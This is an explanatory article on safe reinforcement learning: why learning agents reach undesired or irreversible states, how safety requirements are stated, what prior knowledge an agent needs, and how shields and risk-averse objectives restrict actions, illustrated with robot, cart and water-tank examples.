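# Keeping a Learning Agent Away from Undesired States by Restricting Its Actions or Making It Risk-Averse

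## Why a learning agent ends up in undesired states

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting and observing the results. The agent receives a score rather than the right answers, and it learns to favor actions that raise the score. Programs trained this way play Go and backgammon and control robots. Because the agent learns from the results of its own actions, it will sometimes take bad ones, and outside a simulator a bad action can wreck a machine or hurt someone.

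Safe reinforcement learning studies how to keep a learning agent out of undesired states, which are states of the world that the designer wants the agent to enter never or only very rarely. One family of methods uses knowledge the designer has before learning starts, such as where the ground is and how a helicopter falls. The designer uses this knowledge either to restrict which actions the agent can choose or to change the agent's goal so that cautious behaviour scores best.

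### The basic vocabulary, with a delivery robot

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point for every time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that somebody destroys the robot. A detour takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd.

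The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the robot is, whether it has a parcel and whether it still works. In each state the agent picks an *action*, such as turning left, and the world moves to a new state. This move is called a *transition* and may be partly random. A *world model* describes which states can follow from each state and action; the agent may receive one in advance or have to learn it. The *reward* is the number the agent gets at each step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process if the next state depends only on the present state and action.

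The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later. The standard goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

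On a single trip, the direct route earns about 89 points on average (a 99% chance of 90), against 80 for the detour. But the detour earns more over enough trips, because a robot that always takes the direct route completes only 99 deliveries on average before somebody destroys it, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot that takes the detour passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

So a designer who counts every future point in full gets a careful robot without asking for one. Discounting future points can remove that caution. If each trip counts for 0.95 as much as the one before, the direct route is worth about 1,497 points and the detour 1,600, so the robot still takes the detour. At 0.9, the direct route is worth 817 and the detour 800, and the policy with the highest expected return sends the robot through the crowd on every trip until somebody destroys it. Even an agent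 that knew the exact risk would end up in the undesired state, because its goal makes the risk worth taking.

At 0.9, a penalty of slightly more than 190 points for destruction would fix this particular case by making the agent choose the detour again. But somebody has to set that number, and an agent without prior knowledge discovers the penalty only by incurring it. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists this among the obstacles to using such algorithms in the real world. The algorithms learn about bad states only by visiting them, but an agent must avoid some mistakes without a single training example.

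### Exploration is blind to danger

An agent that always repeats the best action it has found so far will never discover a better one. A learning agent therefore has to explore, which means taking actions that do not currently look best to learn what they do.

The simplest exploration method is ε-greedy, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated return. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the robot has five actions, one of which drives it off a kerb. Each time it stands at the kerb, it has a 1% chance of driving off by random choice alone, so the chance that this happens at least once in a hundred such moments is about 63%.

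Optimistic exploration can be worse because it deliberately seeks out untested actions. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes R-max, a well-known algorithm of this type, which plans as though every insufficiently tested action gave a bonus equal to the highest reward in the environment. An untested staircase then looks as attractive as anything the robot could find, so the robot heads for the stairs. The bonus disappears only once the robot has enough experience of the action, which is too late if the first attempt breaks the robot.

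*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) calls most exploration methods "blind to the risk of actions". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites experiments by Saunders and colleagues on DQN, a standard agent of that period that used a deep neural network. During training, it made on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes, such as jumping off a cliff. In a video game, such mistakes waste computing time but do the agent no lasting harm, because the game restarts.

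Many robots do much of their exploring in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm, but this helps only as far as the simulator matches the world. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) names spacecraft, surgery and rescue work as tasks where a simulation may leave out important physical details. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations after its release that no laboratory setting contained. In both cases, the agent still has something to learn when its mistakes begin to have real consequences.

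### Mistakes that cannot be undone

How serious a mistake is depends on whether the agent can recover from it. An environment is *ergodic* if every state can be reached from every other by following a suitable policy. Moldovan and Abbeel put this informally as "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A *trap*, by contrast, is a state or group of states that the agent cannot leave, whatever it does. The destroyed delivery robot is in a trap, as are a crashed helicopter and the skier in one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, who goes down into a valley with no lift to bring her back up.

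(The word "ergodic" has other senses, which Baumann and colleagues set out. An ergodic Markov chain, the process that remains once the policy is fixed, must also not cycle with a regular period. An ergodic reward process is one in which a single agent's long-run average equals the average over many agents. In work on safe exploration the word normally means reachability.)

Kosoy reduces the trap to two states. In the first state, action *a* gives the agent 1 point and leaves it where it is. Taking action *b* once moves it to the second state, where it stays forever and earns nothing. If the agent cannot tell this world from one in which *a* and *b* are swapped, no algorithm does well in both, so some knowledge has to come from outside.

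Most mathematical guarantees for reinforcement learning do not cover such worlds. They usually concern *regret*, the difference between the reward the agent collects and the reward the best policy would have collected. An agent counts as having learned the task if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) proves a standard result of this type. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total regret of its algorithm after T steps is at most D·S·√(A·T), where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions in each. D is the diameter of the environment, the average number of steps that the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect.

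The assumption enters the bound through the diameter, D. If D is finite, the bound divided by T shrinks as T grows, so early mistakes matter less and less. A single trap, from which the agent cannot get back, makes D infinite, and the bound then no longer limits regret. A better algorithm would not remove the dependence on D, because Jaksch and colleagues also proved that every algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least with the square root of D.

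Other analyses also leave irreversible mistakes out of the calculation. Some return the agent to its starting point at regular intervals. Others compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. Plaut and colleagues and Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that this comparison doesn't penalize an agent for being in a trap, because the best policy would do just as badly from there. In practice, according to Kosoy, the guarantees hold either where no mistake is fatal or where many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. Algorithms that rely on the second condition to achieve low regret across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

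Cohen and colleagues argue that an algorithm that assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can recover from any mistake, can fail catastrophically in a world with traps, because the assumption lets its designers disregard such failures. This seems right, since most physical systems would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent, as Moldovan and Abbeel observe. Other simplifications are often harmless. For example, an algorithm built for one kind of measurement noise tends to work almost as well on another. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, under one assumption about the environment, agents that keep trying everything end up destroyed or incapacitated.

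Even if the environment were ergodic, the agent could still reach undesired states. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a policy that gives every action some probability visits every state of an ergodic environment in the limit. Those states include any undesired ones. The agent can also leave some undesired states and continue as before. A delivery robot that knocks down a pedestrian can drive on and earn full reward on its next trip, so the mistake is mathematically recoverable even though the pedestrian may be hurt.

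### Limiting the actions or changing the aim

The delivery robot can end up in an undesired state because it tries an action whose result it doesn't know, or because its goal leads it to take a risk that increases its reward on average. Designers have a way to address each cause.

Designers can limit what the agent may do. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a novice learns to fly a model helicopter. She lifts it barely off the ground, sets it down, and for a long time stays low enough that she could switch it off and have it land safely. She experiments only with actions she can recover from. A program can follow a similar rule if some component blocks the actions it couldn't recover from.

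Designers can also change the agent's objective so that it prefers cautious policies. A coin game that Baumann and colleagues discuss shows why maximising the average outcome can be a poor objective even when there is nothing left to explore. A player starts with 100 points and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%, so on average the player's total grows by 5% a round. But after two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, so three players in four have lost points, and the share of winners shrinks as the game goes on. In a simulation of ten players who staked everything, all ten ended close to zero. A standard learning algorithm that could choose its stake did better but still finished with less than it started with. An objective that gives more weight to bad outcomes would favour smaller stakes.

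García and Fernández used a similar division in their 2015 survey. Their classification is now mainly of historical interest, but it was the first to be widely used in the field, and its terms still appear. The first group of methods changes the objective. Some judge a policy by its worst case, some trade return against a measure of risk such as variance, some maximise return subject to a constraint, and a few use measures from finance. The second group leaves the objective alone and changes how the agent explores. Most of these methods use outside knowledge: initial information about the task, demonstrations by a teacher, or a teacher's advice during learning. The rest use a measure of risk to guide exploration.

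García and Fernández acknowledge that the two categories overlap, because an agent with a different objective also explores differently. The exploration category therefore strictly includes the other. Moldovan and Abbeel's method, for example, determines which exploratory policies the agent may follow, yet it appears in the survey under changed objectives because it takes the form of a constraint on an optimisation problem. The division is more useful for asking whether a method changes the agent's choices or its goal than for sorting methods into separate categories.

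Later authors divide the methods into finer categories. The safety chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has one part on constrained decision processes, another on shields and action masks (components that block or replace actions) and recovery policies, and a further part on risk-sensitive safety and reachability. Applied work draws on several of these methods at once. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that includes experiments with autonomous valet parking, lists constrained learning and shielding among the remedies for catastrophic failures during exploration.

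### "Concrete Problems" and the trouble with lists

Most of this work came out of control engineering and robotics. It entered the field of AI safety largely through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including safe exploration. Its running example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Two years later, Everitt and colleagues noted that DeepMind's list of problems also included safe exploration.

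Parts of the paper are now dated, such as its remark that nobody had yet tested the risk-sensitive methods with deep neural networks. Its explanation of why the usual engineering fix is not always enough has aged better. The designers of a robot helicopter that learns to fly, for example, can program it to override the learned policy whenever it comes too close to the ground, and to spin its propellers and climb. Amodei and colleagues agree that this works well as long as only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand.

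The climb has the same parts as more elaborate methods: an undesired state (hitting the ground), a test for when it is near, and a trusted manoeuvre that leads away from it. It works only if the altimeter is right, the helicopter still has time to climb when the test detects danger, and the air above is clear. An engineer can check all three conditions for one helicopter over an open field.

An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail in many ways, and Amodei and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could write a rule against each. Besides taking a lot of work to write, such rules cover only the hazards that designers anticipate, and exploration takes the agent into situations they did not think about. There are more of these situations when the agent has a wider range of action.

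Several of the paper's remedies specify what is safe instead of listing what is dangerous. In what it calls bounded exploration, the designer marks out a part of the state space where even the worst action is recoverable or does limited harm, and lets the agent run freely inside it. For example, a quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, because there is time for a person or another policy to rescue it. If the agent also has a trusted policy and a model of its surroundings, it can dive towards the ground, as long as the trusted policy could still pull out. The agent can also ask a person to approve risky actions, though it may explore too fast, or too often, for anyone to keep up. An unforeseen hazard outside the boundary does no damage as long as the agent stays inside, but a hazard in the area the designer assumed was safe remains as dangerous as before.

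## Stating what to avoid and what is assumed about the world

Before an agent can explore within limits, the designer has to write down what it must avoid, in a form that a program can check. The designer also has to decide what to assume about the world, because the agent's experience cannot show whether an action it has never tried is safe. These decisions largely determine how strong a guarantee the method can give.

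### Four forms of safety requirement

The simplest way to state what to avoid is to list forbidden states. For the delivery robot, the list might contain every position that is beyond the edge of the kerb or overlaps with a pedestrian. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) recommends this form for robots in hazardous places such as disaster sites. Designers often narrow the list to what the agent can control. For example, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes "legal safety" in autonomous driving, which leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the car could not have prevented.

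A designer who cannot name the bad states in advance can set a threshold on a measured quantity. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) does this for a rover on unmapped terrain, which may visit only places whose safety value is above the threshold. The threshold can also vary over time, as a speed limit does during a drive.

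Other requirements concern the order or timing of events. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. They write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". In the formula G(r ∨ Xg), G means "always", ∨ means "or" and X means "next", so the formula says that at every step, r is true now or g is true one step later.

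A rule of this type counts as a safety rule only if every violation becomes final after a finite number of steps. "The drone must eventually reach its target" is not a safety rule, because a drone that has not yet arrived still could. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The drone must reach its target within 30 minutes", which is a safety rule because nothing the drone does after the deadline can repair the failure. A program can turn any such safety rule into a list of forbidden states by adding a memory to the state. For the valve, the memory is a timer that starts when the valve opens, and the forbidden states are those in which the valve has closed before the timer reaches three seconds.

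Rules about sequences of actions can be less restrictive than bans on single actions. In *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, Chen (2023) describes a wheeled robot with a faulty motor that is more likely to fail if the robot turns right twice in a row. Banning all right turns would protect the motor but might rule out the best route. If only consecutive right turns are banned, whether the robot may turn right at a given corner depends on how it got there. It can therefore still try every action in every state, which it needs to do to be sure of finding the best policy. Some sequence rules do make this impossible. For example, if the robot may move right only after two upward moves, it can never move right in the bottom two rows of Chen's four-by-four grid.

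The fourth form is a cap on accumulated cost. The designer gives each step a cost, separate from the reward, and limits the total. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from robotics, where the cost can stand for collisions while the reward encourages the robot to reach its goal. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) argues that this separation stops an agent from making up for harmful behaviour with a high reward. The cap can apply to the total in every run or only to the average over runs. An average cap of 1 per run allows one run in a hundred to cost 100, as long as the others cost nothing.

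Designers can often convert one form of constraint into another, as Wachi and colleagues prove. They can turn a list of forbidden states into a cost by assigning 1 to each step in a forbidden state and 0 to every other step. A cap on the total cost in every run becomes a threshold at each step if the program tracks how much of the cap remains. For example, if the cap is 10 and the total so far is 7, the agent may not take a step with a cost above 3. Since the chance of ever entering a forbidden state is at most the expected number of visits, a cap of 0.01 on expected visits keeps that chance to 1% or less.

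This last conversion works only if late visits count in full, but many methods discount future costs the same way they discount future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a visit at step 500 counts as less than 0.007, so a policy that is certain to crash at step 500, ending the run, would satisfy the cap of 0.01.

### Why the agent needs outside knowledge

Kosoy's two-state trap showed that an agent starting from nothing needs some outside knowledge, and even an agent with long experience still needs it. Suppose the delivery robot has worked in a district for months but has never driven down one particular ramp. The ramp could lead to a shortcut that would raise the robot's reward on every future trip, or it could end in a canal, and both possibilities fit everything the robot has observed. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

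The robot chooses its actions based on what it has observed, perhaps with some randomness. Until it tries the ramp, its observations are the same in both worlds, so the probability *p* that it ever tries the ramp must also be the same. It therefore ends up in the canal with probability *p* in the canal world and misses the short cut with probability 1 − *p* in the short-cut world. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. A better algorithm, a faster computer or more data about other streets could change *p*, but could not make both probabilities small.

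A warning sign helps an agent only if the agent already knows that what the sign indicates is dangerous. For example, a robot that doesn't know water is dangerous can't learn this from the sound of water alone, because the sound could be the same in a world where water is harmless.

The robot could stay out of the canal by never trying the ramp, but only because it already has other actions that it knows to be safe. At the first step, it hasn't tried anything, so it doesn't know which actions are safe. Suppose exactly one of its five actions is fatal. The probabilities of choosing each action add up to 1, so at least one action has a 20% chance or more of being chosen, and that action could be the fatal one. Waiting is also an action and can be fatal too, since a flying drone falls if it does nothing.

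Yang's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, includes the proposition that nobody can ensure safety during training without prior knowledge. An agent without that knowledge can still learn to be safe from its early mistakes, if they are survivable.

### Six kinds of knowledge

A method can avoid the problem either because the designer rules out one of the two worlds in advance or because the agent can find out which world it is in without trying the action. The table lists the kinds of knowledge designers commonly use for this.

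| Knowledge | What the designer assumes | What it buys | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model with bounded disturbance | The model includes every state that can follow an action, even under the worst wind, friction or measurement error | A program can reject a dangerous action before the agent tries it | Krasowski and colleagues |
| Safe starting set | The agent begins in states that the designer knows to be safe | The agent can gather its first evidence without risk | Turchetta and colleagues |
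| Smoothness of the danger | Similar states are similarly dangerous, and the danger changes no faster than a known rate | A measurement in one state is evidence about nearby states | Turchetta and colleagues |
| Backup policy | A trusted policy stays within the safety limit | The agent can experiment as long as the backup policy can still take over in time | Wendl and colleagues |
| Mentor | A person or trusted policy chooses well when the agent asks | The agent can learn which action to take without trying the dangerous ones | Plaut and colleagues |
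| Simulator | The simulator differs from the real world by a bounded amount | The agent makes its dangerous mistakes where they do no harm | As and colleagues |

A world model is the most powerful of these and often the hardest to get. It can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a model for a package-carrying drone can omit the temperature and the destination, since neither affects whether the drone hits a building. The model can also be imprecise, as long as it errs on the side of including too many possibilities, but then it may block safe actions. If it allows for gusts that push the drone 5 metres sideways, the drone can't fly down the middle of a street 8 metres wide, even if real gusts never push it more than 2 metres. Most methods that block actions assume that the designer knows at least the safety-relevant part of the world, which *Probabilistic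 Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a strong assumption.

Other kinds of knowledge work mainly in combination. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the agent starts in a safe location, but a safe start alone provides no information about anywhere else. The smoothness assumption supplies it. If the rover knows that its present location is at least 10 units above the safety threshold, and that the value changes by at most 2 units per metre, then every point within 5 metres is also safe. (The method also assumes that the rover knows where each move will take it, and requires a safe way back.)

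Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that the task is impossible if the danger can jump suddenly from one state to the next. Some dangers do, such as when a wheel moves 2 centimetres and goes over the edge of a kerb. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and Shah (2020) consider smoothness assumptions, which rule out such jumps, unworkable for autonomous driving and some other applications. They propose an automatic instructor that steps in when the agent is about to violate a constraint. The instructor doesn't need to know how to do the task or how the environment works, but somebody still has to equip it to recognise danger and move the agent out of it.

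A backup policy also requires assumptions about the world, because the agent has to predict whether the policy could still take over after the next action. Wendl and colleagues therefore assume that the dynamics are smooth and that the learned model's margins of error contain the true dynamics with high probability.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help and apply the answer to similar situations. They prove that in the worst case the agent either has to keep asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But both the risk and the rate of asking fall towards zero if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn.

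With a simulator, what matters is how far a small error can spread. As and colleagues train a policy across many simulated versions of a robot with different physical properties. They prove a bound on the cost in the real world:

real cost ≤ simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average gap

Here the gap is the distance between the simulator's predicted next state and the actual one, γ is the discount factor, and L measures how sharply future cost can change between nearby states. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99 times L, so small errors at each step can produce a large error in the predicted total cost.

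Measuring the gap between simulation and the real robot requires data from the real robot. SPiDR, proposed by As and colleagues, instead adds a penalty wherever the simulated versions of the robot predict different next states. Policies trained this way stayed within their cost limits on two physical robots. Differences between the simulated predictions are a reasonable stand-in for the gap if the real robot resembles the simulated ones, but simulators that all leave out the same effect will make matching predictions that are wrong.

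### Hard, probabilistic and average guarantees

A *hard guarantee* means that no violation occurs as long as the assumptions hold. Krasowski and colleagues derive it by induction. The agent starts in a state where at least one action is verified as safe. An action is verified only if every state that could follow it is safe and also has a verified action, so the agent never runs out of safe choices. Because the check doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, the guarantee covers training as well as deployment. The guarantee does depend on the model, so a hazard that the model leaves out can still cause a violation.

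A *probabilistic guarantee* sets a minimum probability that no violation occurs. The designer also has to state the period the guarantee covers. A drone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision on each flight has a more than 99% chance of colliding at least once in 5,000 flights. Könighofer and colleagues therefore often limit the guarantee to a finite period, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

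Some probabilistic guarantees combine the chance that estimates about the world are wrong with the chance of a violation if they are right. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for each unknown transition probability from earlier runs or a simulator. They then permit only behaviour that would be safe enough for the worst values in those ranges. Suppose the ranges contain the true values with 99% confidence and, if they do, the permitted behaviour breaks the rule in at most 5% of runs. The total chance of a violation in a run is then at most about 6%, both during and after training.

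An *average guarantee* limits the average amount of violation. Because any single run can exceed the limit, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes such guarantees as unsuitable for highly safety-critical uses. An average guarantee can itself hold with a stated probability. For example, under their assumptions, Wendl and colleagues keep the expected cost of every training episode below its limit with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ that the designer chooses.

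Guarantees of safety on average often cover only the finished policy. Wachi and colleagues list 17 works in which the agent learns by interaction under a cap on expected total cost. Only one has a proof of safety during training, and 11 have no proof of safety at all. Of eight works that require the agent to stay within a fixed threshold at every step with certainty, seven have a proof that covers training. This is probably because a limit on every step applies from the first step, so researchers who choose it have to give the agent outside knowledge from the start.

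A guarantee that covers only the finished policy may be enough if all training takes place in an accurate simulator. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that many other real-world systems need to be safe during training. Agents that learn only from recorded data do no harm while they learn, because they don't act, but the resulting policy still has to be safe when it is used.

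### How the available knowledge decides the method

Restricting an agent's actions requires a way to judge an action before the agent takes it. A model that covers every relevant disturbance makes this possible and can support a hard guarantee. Even with a sound model, the requirement may be so strict that no action counts as safe. For example, a drone may be unable to rule out a collision if other aircraft fly erratically. In such cases, Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the requirement where possible, for instance by accepting a small risk.

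Krasowski and colleagues conclude that without such a model, hard guarantees are impossible and only weaker methods remain. Some of these methods are probabilistic, and others build safety into the agent's objective, for example by making the agent risk-averse. The second type needs no explicit model because the agent learns about danger from experience. Krasowski and colleagues recommend it where unsafe actions cause no major damage.

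García and Fernández note that an agent can estimate its chance of ending in an error state only by visiting error states repeatedly. Unless mistakes do little harm, a risk-averse agent therefore also needs outside knowledge, from a simulator or records of past accidents, to learn which outcomes to avoid.

The delivery robot could use both approaches. The designer has a map of the kerbs and knows how far the robot rolls before it stops, so a program can block any action that would take it over the edge. Nobody can model every person in the crowd, but records of past trips may show that somebody destroys the robot on 1% of them, and with that figure a risk-averse objective can make the robot favour the detour. The designer has neither a map nor records for the untried ramp. A restriction could only forbid the ramp, and a sufficiently cautious objective would also make the robot avoid it. Either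 way, the robot will never find the short cut unless it can ask somebody who knows where the ramp leads.

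## Working out which actions are safe

To keep the delivery robot on the pavement, a program has to determine at each moment which actions are safe. It must block more than the actions that lead straight over the kerb, because the robot takes time to stop. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Once the car can no longer stop in time, blocking actions cannot prevent it from going over, even though it is still on solid ground.

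The program therefore also has to avoid every state from which the agent may end up in an undesired state whatever it does. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call these states and the undesired states together the "effective" unsafe set. In their air traffic example, two aircraft are in an undesired state when they are within five miles of each other. The effective unsafe set also contains states in which the aircraft are farther apart, but one pilot could no longer keep them five miles apart if the other turned the wrong way.

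The states outside this set form the *safe region*. In each of them, the agent has at least one action that is certain, under the world model, to keep it in the region. Any such action is a *permitted action*. Control engineers call such a region a control invariant set.

### Working backwards from the edge

Suppose a cart is d cells from the last cell of a platform and moves towards it at speed v. At each step it changes its speed by +1, 0 or −1 (never going below 0), and then moves as many cells as its new speed. It falls if it moves past the last cell.

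A program can find the safe region by starting with too many states and removing the bad ones:

1. Start with every state in which the cart is on the platform.
2. For each state, check whether some action leads to a state that is still in the set.
3. Remove the states that have no such action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round removes nothing.

The table shows the smallest distance d that remains in the set after each round, for speeds up to 5.

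| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

At speed 4 with 2 cells left, even braking moves the cart 3 cells, so round 1 removes this state. At speed 4 with 4 cells left, braking takes the cart to speed 3 with 1 cell left. Round 1 already removed that state, so round 2 removes this one. A fifth round removes nothing.

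The last column follows from how far a cart travels before it stops if it brakes at every step, which is (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells. No other choice of actions leaves the cart with more room or less speed, so a state is safe exactly when d is at least v(v − 1)/2.

At d = 6 and v = 3, the cart has three options:

- Braking leads to speed 2 with 4 cells left. The cart needs 1, so braking is a permitted action.
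- Holding its speed leads to speed 3 with 3 cells left. The cart needs exactly 3, so holding is also a permitted action.
- Accelerating leads to speed 4 with 2 cells left. The cart needs 6, so accelerating is not a permitted action.

A program that blocked only actions leading straight over the edge would have let the cart accelerate.

### Treating the environment as an opponent

Now suppose the floor is slippery, and on any step in which the cart moves, it may slide one extra cell. To be certain of safety, the program has to assume the worst. It treats the floor as an opponent who learns which action the cart has chosen and then decides whether it slides. A state stays in the set only if the cart has some action that works against both of the opponent's choices. If Wₙ is the set after n rounds, the rule is:

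Wₙ₊₁ = all states in Wₙ that have an action after which every possible next state is in Wₙ

Braking from speed v now takes up to v + (v − 1) + … + 2 cells, because each moving step can be one cell longer. When v is at least 1, the cart is therefore safe exactly when d is at least (v − 1)(v + 2)/2. At speed 3 the cart needs 5 cells instead of 3, and at speed 5 it needs 14 instead of 10.

At d = 6 and v = 3, the cart is still in the safe region, but braking is the only safe action. In the worst case, braking leaves it at speed 2 with 3 cells left, and it needs 2 to be sure of stopping. Holding its speed could leave it at speed 3 with 2 cells left, and it needs 5. If it slid on that step, it would fall even if the floor were dry from then on.

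The calculation lets the opponent move second, even though a real floor doesn't react to the cart, because one of the possible disturbances will turn out to be the worst for the chosen action. Bansal and colleagues give this reason for disturbances in general. The calculation ignores how likely the worst disturbance is, so it would give the same answer whether the cart slid once a day or on every step.

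### Shields built from temporal logic

Alshiekh and colleagues use the same backward computation to build shields that enforce rules written in temporal logic. Each shield is built from two automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions that a program can follow. One automaton tracks the rules, including any timers. The other, called an abstraction, is a coarse world model that must allow everything the real environment could do.

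Each pair of states, one from each automaton, is a position in a game. On each turn, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent's side picks an action. The agent's side wins if it never breaks a rule. A program works backwards to find the *winning region*, the positions from which the agent's side can always win, and the shield permits exactly the actions certain to lead into it.

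One example is a water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 positions. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could flow out before the valve may reopen. The agent learns to save energy within these limits.

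Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded agent never breaks a rule as long as the environment stays within the abstraction. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next.

If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, both proofs stop applying. The game then counts as won, so the shield no longer has to block any action. The designer needs a separate response to that event, such as switching the machine off.

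The computation is fast for small problems. Alshiekh and colleagues built each shield for the tank, two grid worlds and a simple driving task in 2 seconds or less. But the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions, as Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. Ten moving obstacles that can each be in 100 places have 10²⁰ possible combinations of positions.

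A shield can also be slow. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) tested five trained navigation policies with a shield that can handle continuous measurements. The shield prevented all collisions and changed only about 5% to 11% of the actions, but checking every action made the policies 31 to 40 times slower. They reduce this slowdown by first proving in which situations the policy is safe by itself, then using the shield only in the others.

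### Allowing a small risk

Planning for the worst case can rule out almost every action. If the cart's brakes fail on one step in a million, a worst-case plan has to allow for them failing every time, so the only certain way to stay on the platform is never to move. In such cases, designers use a *probabilistic shield*, which permits actions with a small enough chance of harm.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues calculate, for each action, the lowest possible chance of a violation within the next k steps. Their shield blocks an action if this chance is too far above that of the safest action available. Because the threshold is relative, the agent always has at least one action left, even in a state where every option is risky. To avoid analysing every state in advance, they run the calculation while the agent is on its way to its next decision. For example, the shield can analyse the turns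 at the end of a corridor while a service robot is still driving down it. The robot has to be able to wait if the calculation isn't finished in time. Because the calculation covers only k steps, it can also miss later dangers, so the robot can reach a state from which every action is likely to lead to a violation.

Even with an unlimited horizon, a threshold on each action doesn't limit the total risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* with an agent that faces three risks in a row, each with a 10% chance of harm. It can avoid the first two but not the third. Its total risk is 10% if it avoids both, 19% if it takes one of them, and 27.1% if it takes both. With a limit of 20%, the agent may take either avoidable risk but not both. A shield based only on the current state can't enforce this, because the two decisions appear equally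 dangerous. It either permits both risks, which lets the total exceed the limit, or blocks both, which is stricter than necessary.

A shield that keeps a record of the agent's earlier actions solves this example but fails in others. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly door, and the limit on the risk of death is 50%. A policy that takes the deadly door in only one of the rooms is within the limit, while a policy that takes it in both is certain to die. When the agent tries to take the deadly door in the first room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the second. Heck and colleagues use a decision problem of this form to prove that a shield that allows some risk cannot, in general, stop every unsafe policy without also restricting some safe ones, although a shield that allows no risk can.

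The designer has to decide whether the shield should err towards caution or permissiveness. Heck and colleagues describe a pessimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in the other room. This keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments the shield was no more permissive than one that allows no avoidable risk. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the other room. It never blocks a safe policy, but it can allow an unsafe one.

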